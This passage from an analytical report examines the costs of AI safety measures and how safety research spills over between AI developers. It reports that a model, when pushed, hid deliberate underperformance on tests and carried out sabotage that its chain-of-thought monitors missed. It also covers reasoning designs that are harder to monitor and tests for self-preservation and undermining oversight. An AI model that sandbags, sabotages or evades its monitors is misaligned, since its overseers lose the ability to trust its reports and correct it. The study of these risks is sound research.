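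A development tax is the cost of the alignment work itself, including researchers, human raters and computing power. Leike's "pretty rough" guess is that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Since the final training runs needed little compute, most of the money probably went on people and experiments. Leike thought aligning a model ten times larger would take a similar amount of work. If so, the development tax becomes a smaller share of the total development cost as models get more expensive.

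A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between training a model and aligning it well enough to release. OpenAI took about nine months to do this for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, his team could reuse its code and data to produce a fairly good model in three months. He did not expect this speed to last, because people would struggle to judge the work of more capable models, and the methods for training such models were still in development.

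### The tax as a formula

All three costs fit into one expression. Let V₀ be what the unaligned system would earn its developer, V₁ what the aligned system earns, and C the added cost of aligning it. The tax is then

t = (V₀ − V₁ + C) / V₀.

Lost performance and delay both reduce V₁, while development and running costs go into C.

Suppose a company sells a chemistry assistant that would earn $100 million a year without safeguards. The company adds a filter that blocks questions about weapons. The filter also blocks a few innocent questions, so some customers leave and revenue falls to $97 million. Running the filter costs another $5 million. The alignment tax is the $3 million in lost revenue plus the $5 million in running costs, or 8% of the original revenue.

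Suppose a company has a model that only continues the text it receives and would earn $100 million. Training it to follow instructions costs $20 million and raises revenue to $150 million. The tax is (100 − 150 + 20) / 100, or −30%.

The formula counts only money that reaches the developer, so it leaves out the benefit to anyone the chemistry filter saves from poisoning. A safeguard with a positive tax can therefore still be a good investment for society, and a developer may need to do more even when the tax is negative.

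Published studies measure parts of the formula. They report points of accuracy, percentages of computing power or numbers of wrongful refusals, but not what customers would pay to reverse these losses. Some also define the tax so that it cannot be negative. Sun and colleagues (discussed below) count any loss of reasoning ability as a tax and any gain as zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which assumes the answer to a question that should be settled by evidence.

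### Early measurements on chatbots

InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including question answering and translation. A model trained only on what raters reward can lose skills that this training does not use. Leike reports that OpenAI's researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text, so that the model kept training on ordinary text prediction while it learned to follow instructions.

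Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that RLHF lowered their small models' scores on standard tests, but their larger models scored as well or better after it. This was encouraging for developers, whose commercial models are large.

The 2025 survey describes a later study by Lin and colleagues in which RLHF still made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tried was model merging, which combines the model's parameters from before and after RLHF. It reduced the losses but did not eliminate them.

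### Safety training for reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long series of steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Developers began releasing such models in late 2024, and researchers soon found that safety training could damage them badly.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started with s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Reasoning training had made it much better at difficult problems but also much more likely to answer harmful questions. The team then trained it on 1,000 examples of refusals from one of two datasets. Refusals follow brief reasoning in DirectRefusal, which the team built, and long reasoning in SafeChain, which other researchers built. The team measured the model's accuracy on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and counted its harmful answers to 1,000 test questions.

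| | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model almost completely safe on this test, but the model lost more accuracy than it had gained from reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. The development tax was tiny by comparison, because each round of safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips.

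When Huang and colleagues trained a different model, made by DeepSeek, on SafeChain, its score on the science test fell by only 1 point. A related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's examples, so they guessed that safety training lowers a model's score less when the examples resemble its own writing. The share of harmful answers also fell less, from 50.7% to 42.1%.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the guess on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. They had the model rewrite each safety example in its own words, threw out rewrites that were rambling or included comments on the task, and kept the original example where a rewrite failed. They then trained the model on the resulting set. The model's average accuracy before safety training was 57.8%.

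| Safety dataset | Accuracy after training on the original examples | Accuracy after training on the rewritten examples |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% |

With the rewritten examples, the model still behaved safely on 96–98% of the test prompts, compared with 38% before any safety training. So a good part of the original loss came from how the examples were written rather than from safety itself. Xie and colleagues also found that as few as 10 examples could train the model to refuse, which suggests it could already distinguish harmful requests. But even the best of these models lost 9 points of accuracy, enough for a customer to notice.

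Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, came closer to removing the loss. Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps. At each step, Sun and colleagues worked out one direction of change that would improve safety, s, and another that would improve reasoning, r. If the two conflicted, meaning that their inner product s·r was negative, they replaced s with

s′ = s − (s·r / |r|²) r.

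This removes the part of the safety step that would undo the reasoning. For example, with r = (0, 1) and s = (3, −1), the corrected step is (3, 0), which keeps the movement to the right and removes the downward movement. The guarantee is exact only for very small steps. Sun and colleagues also kept mathematics and programming problems in the training mix, much as OpenAI had kept ordinary text in InstructGPT's.

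Sun and colleagues say their method effectively eliminates the safety tax. On a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy fell from 65.5% to 64.8% while the average safety score rose from 44 to 93. On a 671-billion-parameter model, the score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

By their own definition it nearly does, but the definition leaves out refusals. Before safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Afterward it refused 22.3%, even with extra training meant to prevent the problem, and 47.7% without it. Its score on one programming test also fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, a drop that the averages don't show. That matters because programming is one of the things businesses buy these models for.

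None of these numbers is a good estimate of how much ability a large developer's models lose to safety training. University researchers added safety to finished open models, and two of the three studies trained on safety examples alone. Huang and colleagues call their procedure simplified. A developer that plans for safety from the start can mix its data and adjust the balance over many attempts. The studies do show that a careless method can remove most of a model's reasoning ability while a careful one removes very little, so research on the method is valuable.

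### Filters around the model

A developer can also add filters around a model instead of changing the model itself. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair of them, one for requests and one for answers. Anthropic wrote rules for what the filters should allow (recipes for mustard) and forbid (recipes for mustard gas), and had its model Claude generate training examples from those rules. An early prototype resisted attack well but refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power.

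The improved version cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Running it took 23.7% more computing power than running the model alone. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Anthropic described this in 2025 as "only minimal additional cost". But its own researchers Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the computing cost and the refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of the system, and they set out to reduce both.

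A single filter that reads requests and answers together was harder to fool than the earlier pair of filters, but it cost about 50% more. The researchers then put a small, cheap filter in front of it, which checks all traffic and passes on roughly a tenth. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. Finally, they replaced the cheap filter with a probe, a simple formula that checks the calculations the main model has already made for signs of harmful content. The finished system costs about a fortieth as much as the single filter.

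Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the remaining overhead at about 1% on traffic to Claude Opus 4, one of the company's large models. This agrees with the other figures, since 23.7% increased by half is about 36%, and a fortieth of that is 0.9%. Over a month of traffic on another model, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

Suppose the chemistry company above spends $40 million a year on computing power. The 2025 filters would add $9.5 million, or 9.5% of what the unguarded product earns. The 2026 system would add $0.4 million. The probe came out of Anthropic's interpretability research, so work intended to understand models also reduced the cost of a safeguard. This fits Richard Nelson's argument that basic research often has practical uses nobody planned.

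### Keeping the reasoning readable

Developers use a second model, called a monitor, to check a model's chain of thought for signs of cheating, lying or going beyond its instructions. This works only if the chain of thought reflects what the model is doing, and keeping it that way has a cost.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour that overseers care about. In almost every setting OpenAI tested, a monitor predicted these properties much better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and answers.

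To measure what developers give up by making a model's reasoning easier to monitor, OpenAI trained a series of models whose initial training varied about a hundredfold in computing power. It gave them all the same further training on mathematics, science and programming, let each one reason for shorter or longer periods, and compared models that were equally capable. A small model that reasons for longer can match a large model that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor because it writes out more of its thinking, but it needs more computing power to do so. If the developer used that extra power to let the large model reason for longer, it would get a slightly more capable system that was harder to monitor. OpenAI calls this sacrifice a monitorability tax and says that developers may have to accept it as they use models where more is at stake.

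OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences between model sizes may be due to chance. It also left out how long customers wait for an answer, and a small model that reasons at length may be slow.

A design that became public in September 2026 could make readable reasoning much more expensive by comparison. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* that OpenAI built part of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, as a "looped Transformer". An ordinary reasoning model writes down each step and reads it back before taking the next. A looped model passes its calculations through the same block of layers several times without writing anything, so part of its reasoning exists only as numbers.

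Kahn reports studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50–90% less computing power. At those rates, a developer that kept the standard design would need two to ten times as much computing power for the same work. On Leike's measure that is a tax of 100% to 900%, far more than the extra computing power Anthropic's filters require. The studies did not include Astra, though, and OpenAI's researchers said they had limited their use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Unreadable reasoning also helps a developer commercially by making it harder for rivals to train their own models on the developer's outputs.

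Several safety researchers told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about what would follow it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that even if OpenAI went no further with such designs, others might. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to the criticism by saying that the company cares deeply about monitoring the chain of thought. He expected this to become harder for reasons unrelated to the architecture.

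### GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, it said that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. The more detailed system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

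OpenAI tested Astra both with its behaviour left alone and while pushing it to evade its monitors, according to the system card quoted in the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*. When pushed, Astra could hide that it was deliberately doing badly on a test, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without the monitors noticing. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages inside innocent-looking text, and took this to mean that the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

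The change was quick. In December 2025, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at the scale it then used did not seem to reduce monitorability much. Earlier in 2026, it also reported that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, even when told they were being monitored. Forkast, a trade news site, reports controllability scores of 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

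The evidence doesn't establish that OpenAI declined to accept the monitorability tax. OpenAI has not attributed the decline to the looped design, and a more capable model might control its writing better whatever its architecture. Astra also did better than its predecessor on OpenAI's alignment tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But a model that is good at keeping incriminating remarks out of its reasoning may also receive fewer flags, and the overview includes no estimate of how much of the improvement this could explain.

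Since the release, OpenAI has run a misalignment monitor whenever Astra uses tools for an outside customer, and it says that this has a "significant compute cost".

### What developers say about the cost

Developers' statements about what safety costs them range from careful measurements to passing remarks.

| Source | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Leike | Developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3 | Rough guess by a senior insider |
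| Anthropic, 2025 | Filters add 23.7% to computing costs | Measurement |
| Anthropic, 2025 | The additional cost is "minimal" | Assertion, which its own researchers later qualified |
| Anthropic, 2026 | New filters add about 1% | Estimate for one model's traffic |
| OpenAI, 2025 | More readable reasoning has a small capability cost | Measurement, with one training run per model |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Monitoring Astra has a "significant compute cost" | Assertion without a figure |
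| OpenAI, 2026 | Astra handles unsafe requests better and refuses fewer harmless ones | OpenAI's own tests, without figures in the overview |

Outsiders can check very little about what safety costs a developer. The most precise figures are for filters, because the developer can run the same model with and without the filter and compare the costs. The cost of aligning the model itself is harder to isolate, since there is usually no unaligned version on sale to compare it with. Developers also have reasons to understate the cost, to reassure customers and investors, or to overstate it, to look conscientious.

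### The case that taxes are small

There are good reasons to think that some safety techniques can succeed even if they limit what an AI system can do. Discussions of AI safety often assume that developers will refuse to use such techniques, or will lose to rivals that don't use them.

Limiting some of a system's abilities can make it more valuable. RLHF greatly narrows the range of text a language model produces, and customers pay for the resulting model because what remains is mostly useful. Businesses often prefer a tool that does fewer things but does them dependably. The results for InstructGPT and Anthropic's larger models fit this well, but those for reasoning models fit less well because careless safety training damaged their abilities in mathematics and science, which customers want.

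Other abilities have no buyers. Nobody needs a business assistant that plans for the next billion years, so a developer could prevent such planning and lose almost no sales. The filters support this argument. Very few honest customers want instructions for making a chemical weapon, so nearly all the cost came from running the filters and from their mistakes. Those were engineering problems, which Anthropic largely solved within a year. The argument does not apply to readable reasoning, because a looped design could save money on every task, including those customers value most.

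Developers also probably don't lose business over every small increase in costs, because a few large companies dominate the market, and companies in that position can often afford some inefficiency. Leike, however, thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, since customers who reach a model through a programming interface can easily switch. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted, though he notes that the products differed in other ways too. Kahn reports that many businesses were complaining about the price of the best models in 2026. But OpenAI was willing to add expensive monitoring to Astra, which suggests that a leading developer can bear some tax. How much it could bear before customers left is unknown.

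Finally, governments can require all developers to adopt a safeguard. This stops any one of them from gaining an advantage by skipping it, but does not reduce its cost.

On the whole, the measurements suggest that people overstate the tax on filters and training methods, which a year or two of research has greatly reduced. The important exception is readable reasoning, where the tax could grow because each new way to save computing power by leaving steps unwritten increases the extra computing power that readable reasoning needs by comparison.

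### What follows from the sign

A technique with a negative alignment tax spreads without anyone having to argue for it. RLHF spread this way, and developers who avoided it would have given up revenue. Safety researchers who invent such a technique can rely on the market to get it adopted, although, as the previous section showed, they may not be the ones who profit.

If the tax is positive, whether a developer adopts a safety measure depends on what else it stands to gain or lose. The chemistry company with its 8% tax might keep the filter because it fears lawsuits, bad publicity or new laws, or because its managers do not want to help poisoners. If those considerations are worth less than $8 million a year to the company, it will remove the filter. If the tax were 2%, many companies that care only a little about these things would keep the filter.

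Research that lowers a positive alignment tax helps every developer that uses the safeguard, which creates another public-good problem. Suppose four developers each spend $10 million a year on the same kind of filter, and $12 million of research would halve that cost for one year's products. Each would save $5 million, so none would fund the research alone, though together they would save $20 million. A developer that spent $30 million on its filter would save $15 million, so it would fund the research for its own benefit. The others would also gain if it published the method, as Anthropic did.

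The large developer, however, has a motive to do the research only if it is going to run the filter anyway. Otherwise it can save the whole $30 million by switching the filter off. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to make safeguards cheaper only if the law, their own policy or their customers already require them.

Leike points out that the tax matters much less for systems that developers do not sell, and he has in mind AI systems that do alignment research. Suppose the computing power for such research would cost 1% as much as developing the next model, and using a well-aligned system adds a 1,000% tax. The research then costs 11% as much as the model. That is a lot of money, but no customer is comparing prices, and a developer could decide to spend it. A tax of the same size on a product would drive away almost every buyer.

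## Benefits to competitors: what developers publish, share and keep secret

Anthropic published the design of its low-cost filters against misuse, so a competitor can build similar ones without repeating the research. If much safety research spills over like this, developers are paying for work that their rivals get free. The severity of this problem depends on how much of the knowledge reaches rivals and what a developer gains by sharing it.

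### How safety knowledge travels

Papers are the most visible way safety research reaches competitors. A released tool, such as a set of tests with the program that runs them, saves rivals more work than a paper because they don't have to rebuild the tool from a description.

Staff who move to a competitor take unpublished knowledge with them. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to three competitors: Anthropic (25%), Meta (21%) and OpenAI (14%). These figures cover research and engineering staff in general, not safety researchers specifically.

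Secrecy can stop rivals from benefiting from a developer's safety research, but they can also fail to benefit from published work. They may lack the know-how, because papers often omit the failed attempts and the judgement behind the final settings. Experiments by Xie and colleagues suggest that copying a rival's safety examples can also damage a model's reasoning.

A rival may also have no interest in the knowledge. A company that doesn't filter out questions about weapons saves nothing when Anthropic makes filters cheaper. Fewer companies then free-ride on Anthropic's work, but the public also benefits less, because a safeguard reduces risk only where a company installs it.

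### What spillovers are worth

Other firms learn from a firm's research, but they also lose sales when it improves that firm's products. Economists call this loss of sales business stealing.

Suppose a research project adds $10 million to a firm's profit, of which $4 million comes from sales taken from a rival, and other firms learn things worth $9 million to them. The project is then worth 10 − 4 + 9 = $15 million to all the firms together. That is more than the $10 million the firm gains, so firms will tend to do too little research of this kind. If the others learned things worth only $1 million, the total would be 10 − 4 + 1 = $7 million, less than the firm's gain, and firms would tend to do too much.

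Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects using data on American firms. Firms that work on similar technology but sell to different customers can learn from each other without competing. Bloom and colleagues therefore measured how close each pair of firms was in technology, using their patents, and how close they were in the market, using their sales.

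The technology measure is

TECH = (Tᵢ · Tⱼ) / (|Tᵢ| |Tⱼ|),

where Tᵢ lists the share of firm i's patents in each technology class. It equals 1 if two firms have the same mix of patents and 0 if they have no class in common. If one firm's patents are half in chips and half in displays, and another's are all in chips, the measure is 0.5 / (√0.5 × 1), or about 0.71. If the second firm has built up $100 million of research, about $71 million of it counts as knowledge available to the first. The market measure works the same way, with shares of sales in different industries.

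Bloom and colleagues then examined how a firm was affected when research grew at companies working on similar technologies, and when it grew at the firm's competitors. A boom can increase both kinds of research and also raise the firm's own value, so they used changes in federal and state tax incentives to isolate the effect of the research. They found that knowledge spillovers outweighed business stealing by enough to make the social return at least twice the private return.

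In the 2018 working paper *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen extended the data to 2015 and covered 1,985 firms. They estimated a marginal social return of 57.7% and a marginal private return of 13.6%, a ratio of about four to one. The estimate is partly sensitive to method. When they used the tax changes, the link between neighbours' research and a firm's market value shrank by two-thirds, but the link with its productivity barely changed.

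These figures make it reasonable to start by assuming that any corporate research has large spillovers, but they don't measure AI safety research. The later data end in 2015, the year OpenAI was founded, and include only firms that had applied for a patent by 2006. AI developers are also unusually close to each other on both measures, since they train similar models and sell them to the same customers. One would therefore expect them to learn a lot from each other's research and also to lose a lot of sales because of it. Bloom and colleagues found lower social returns for small firms because these tend to work in technological niches, a reason that doesn't apply well to companies training large language models.

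Business stealing probably matters most for reliability research. A developer whose coding agent stops deleting files wins customers from its rivals, so part of its return is revenue they lose. Research on preventing epidemics wins very few customers, so its effects on others are mostly the knowledge spillover and the benefit to the public.

### Three counts of published work

No comparable estimate exists for AI safety research, but several people have counted what developers publish.

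For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, all published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, and put each paper in the category that fitted it best. They also asked how each kind of research would help a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products.

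| Category | Papers | Share | Commercial incentives and obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | 39% | Makes products more helpful, often quickly |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | Impresses recruits; may help satisfy rules on explaining decisions |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Allows use in high-stakes settings |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Regulators increasingly ask for them |
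| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% | Some remedies would make agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% | Makes products dependable, but some of the work is very theoretical |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Distant and uncertain payoff |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% | Helps with privacy law |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1 | 1% | Could invite regulation and lawsuits |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | 0% | Useful for agents, but blame for failures is unclear |
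| Controlling untrusted AI systems | 0 | 0% | Little publicity value |

The top four categories contain 86% of the papers, and each offers a company something it can use fairly soon. This fits the argument that developers favour safety work with a commercial payoff. Interpretability fits less well because its payoff is indirect. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the large number of interpretability papers may reflect the history and values of Anthropic, which wrote most of them.

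The counts for the small categories are uncertain. One extra paper would have doubled the count for deliberately misaligned models. The search also missed Melting Pot, DeepMind's set of tests for studying cooperation between AI systems, partly because the title contained none of the search terms. So a count of zero does not mean that nobody was working on the problem.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a much broader sample in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They then used a keyword search, followed by a language model, to select 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They split credit for each paper among its authors' institutions in proportion to the number of authors from each.

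Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for this work than any of the six universities. Citations are a better sign of spillovers than paper counts because they show that other researchers noticed the work, but they do not show that a rival company used the method. OpenAI's true figure is higher because the data omit the main InstructGPT paper, which alone had about 13,000 citations.

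Strauss and colleagues were more concerned about what companies left out. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion or invented facts, compared with 6% of the universities'. Just four papers in the database covered moderation and filtering, which developers use every day. These counts depend on keywords in titles and abstracts, but the gap for filtering is so large that better keywords would probably not close it.

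The two studies identify different gaps. Delaney and colleagues looked for neglected research on future large-scale risks and left out systems already in use, while Strauss and colleagues focused mainly on those systems. Both found that companies concentrate on alignment training and on testing models before release.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) describes a simpler count, in which a language model used titles to classify 59 posts on OpenAI's site, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in DeepMind's index as safety work or not. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic, which surprised the post's author. Anthropic may have written more about its products. It also publishes much of its alignment research on a separate blog, which the count seems to have missed. DeepMind's index includes a lot of natural science, which makes its safety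 share look low.

All these counts measure how much research developers publish, which can differ from how much they do. Suppose a developer's staff write 100 research papers in a year, of which 10 are about safety. It publishes 8 of the safety papers and 12 of the others, and keeps the rest secret because they would help rivals. Safety makes up 40% of the papers it publishes but 10% of the papers its staff wrote. If it published more of its other research, safety's share of its published papers would fall without any change in its safety work.

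Rivals can't read a paper that a developer keeps to itself, so spillovers through papers depend on disclosure. Counts of published papers are therefore good evidence that a large body of safety knowledge is available to competitors, but they are of little help in judging whether developers do enough research.

### Testing a forecast

Delaney and colleagues used their analysis of incentives to predict which research would stay neglected. They named three areas with few papers, where they did not expect companies' incentives to improve much: deliberately misaligned test models, the safety of interacting AI systems, and safety by design. They thought progress in these areas might be slow without help from governments, charities or universities.

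Companies had two reasons to avoid deliberately building misaligned models for research. Clear evidence that a model can be deceptive might lead to new regulation, and a court might be more likely to find a company negligent if the company had known how its product could fail. Delaney and colleagues made an exception for Anthropic, whose researchers pioneered the method.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes training a model to pursue a hidden objective and then asking other teams, who did not know the objective, to investigate the model. Anthropic has since published an open-source replication of the model. The study and the replication are evidence that this research has some commercial use, because a company that expects to audit its own products benefits from practising on a model whose flaw it already knows. They are weak evidence about other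 developers, which lack Anthropic's experience with the method.

The forecast for interacting AI systems looked right at least until March 2025. Strauss and colleagues tracked work on the safety of agents, alone or in groups, and found it "notably absent" from the companies' output even though the companies were building more agents. But their data end only eight months after those of Delaney and colleagues, a short time to test a prediction about several years. The commercial incentive for this work also grows as businesses use more agents, since customers have reason to complain if their purchasing agents negotiate badly with suppliers' agents.

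Safety by design means replacing today's trained neural networks with systems that are safer by construction, such as systems with mathematically proven limits on what they can do. The later counts have no separate category for it, but developers' products suggest that the forecast was right, since OpenAI's 2026 flagship is still a trained neural network despite its unusual looped design. A company that has spent billions on one way of building AI has little reason to fund a replacement that may be less capable for years.

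Delaney and colleagues also predicted that developers would take up control, meaning methods that keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned, provided that outside researchers showed it to be promising. They had found no company papers on it. OpenAI has since done research on monitoring a model's chain of thought and runs a monitor on Astra, which is close to what they predicted. OpenAI needed that work to release a powerful agent. On this limited evidence, developers start to fund neglected research once their own products require it.

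### What developers hold back

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish, by introducing stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers it considered strategically sensitive. The report drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

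Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes one researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now." Google researchers published that paper in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on the design it introduced. It is probably the most expensive spillover in AI's history. According to Nolan, DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community.

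Publication data are consistent with a change at DeepMind but do not prove it. Strauss and colleagues found that DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. They mention competition as a possible reason, along with DeepMind's shift from pure research to building Google's Gemini models. Output also fell at Microsoft and several universities, which suggests that part of the decline had another cause.

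A six-month embargo works like a very short patent, giving the developer a head start before everyone can use the finding. This makes research more profitable for the developer, so it may lead to more research, but it delays the benefit to others. Because companies replace their best models within months, much of a technique's commercial value could be gone by the time the embargo ends. If the technique helps prevent accidents, rivals' customers go without that protection during the embargo.

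The reported restrictions covered more than techniques. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says that, according to researchers, DeepMind held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A short delay can be reasonable when attackers could exploit a weakness before anyone has fixed it. But a poor result embarrasses only Google, while customers and other developers would benefit from knowing about it.

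When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, it also withheld the original chain of thought, which safety researchers want, and showed users a summary. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning as considerations. Monitoring works best if the company does not train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, and OpenAI did not want to show users the unpolished reasoning. Hiding it also kept rivals from training on it.

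Safety and commerce both favoured secrecy here, so there is no way to tell how much each influenced the decision. The secrecy also had a drawback for safety, because outsiders cannot read the original reasoning and must rely largely on OpenAI to learn whether it can still be monitored. OpenAI did publish the finding that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, so developers don't always hide unflattering results.

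Developers' records of what happens when people use their products are probably the largest body of unpublished safety knowledge. From them, developers can see which requests get past their filters and how often an agent goes wrong. The records could help a customer sue, so companies have a reason to keep them private even where publishing them wouldn't help a competitor. Strauss and colleagues propose giving vetted academics access to samples and accredited auditors access to more, with legal protection for companies that take part. They base the proposal on the American rule that requires banks to report suspicious transactions and protects them from lawsuits for doing so.

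### Exchanges between rivals

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their findings on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025), by Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, describes Anthropic's tests, which looked for flattery, attempts at self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to undermine oversight. Some safeguards outside the models were turned off, so the results do not show how the finished products behave.

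Bowman and colleagues note that companies publish much of their work on alignment tests late or not at all, which limits how much they learn from each other. Anthropic and OpenAI got round this by running their tests on each other's models. Each learned how its own models did on the other's tests, and neither had to give its tests away. Neither was a free rider, because each did work in return for the other's.

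Exchanges like this can reduce underprovision among a few companies that all have something to offer. They do less for a small developer with no tests worth trading. The public can't take part, although it benefits if the companies fix what they find. The published results also have some advertising value. OpenAI (2025) gives accountability and transparency as reasons for the exercise, and adds in its introduction that its newer model, GPT-5, had improved substantially on problems such as flattery and invented facts.

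Anthropic gave competitors a more one-sided benefit when it published detailed accounts in 2025 and 2026 of how its filters work, what they cost and how often they fail. Delaney and colleagues had expected robustness research to be especially likely to stay unpublished, because attackers could learn from it. Anthropic may have judged that attackers would gain little, or that the company would gain more.

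### Why a firm gives research away

One commercial motive for publishing is recruitment, since many researchers want to publish and a company that lets them can hire people who would otherwise go elsewhere. Zeki's researchers think DeepMind's publication rules may have weakened its appeal. According to Nolan, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. The publication rules probably explain only part of this fall, because current and former staff mentioned many other reasons for leaving, including large cash offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public.

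A reputation for safety can attract customers as well as staff, and may help a developer deal with governments. Publishing also lets a company influence standards. If a regulator adopts tests that a developer has designed, the developer already knows how to run them, while its rivals have to adapt. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies may design tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass.

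A company that shares its work sometimes gets research in return. Google DeepMind ran a competition for new ways to make a model forget things, and more than a thousand teams entered. By publishing a well-defined problem, the company received far more attempts at a solution than its own staff could have made.

A developer may also publish safety research because a rival's accident could hurt its own business. Suppose there is a 4% chance this year that a competitor's model causes a disaster, after which new laws and frightened customers would cost the developer $500 million. If publishing a safeguard would cut the chance to 2%, the developer's expected gain is 2% of $500 million, or $10 million. It should publish if the advantage it would lose over its rivals is worth less than that. This assumes that the competitor would adopt the safeguard and that customers would blame the whole industry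 for an accident. If they would blame only the competitor, its accident could bring the developer new business, and the developer would no longer have this reason to publish.

These motives increase the private return to safety research and so reduce underprovision. In the earlier example, a developer pays $4 million for each unit of research and gains 10 − q million dollars from the marginal unit, while outsiders gain 6 − 0.5q million. It buys 6 units when 8 would be best. If publishing each unit also brings it $1 million worth of recruits from its rivals, it buys until 11 − q = 4, which is 7 units. The best quantity is still 8, because the developer's gain in recruits is its rivals' loss. If the recruits were worth $2 million per unit, the developer would buy 8 units, and if they were worth $3 million it would buy 9, which is too many.

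No market mechanism keeps the recruits and reputation a developer gains from publishing in proportion to the benefit to outsiders. A clever interpretability paper may earn a developer more admiration than its usefulness to others justifies. A company gets very little credit for reporting how often its safeguards failed last month, although other developers could use that information to prevent the same failures.

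## Harm to outsiders and losses larger than the firm

A developer can keep its safety research secret from rivals, but this makes no difference to people who are neither its rivals nor its customers. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the patients suffer whether or not the developer published its research.

The remedies differ too. A government can pay developers to share more knowledge, and it can make them compensate the people their systems harm. A developer that had to pay for all the harm its systems caused would gain as much as the victims from preventing it, so it would have a commercial reason to fund safety research. How well this works depends on how much of the harm developers pay for.

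### Costs that fall on third parties

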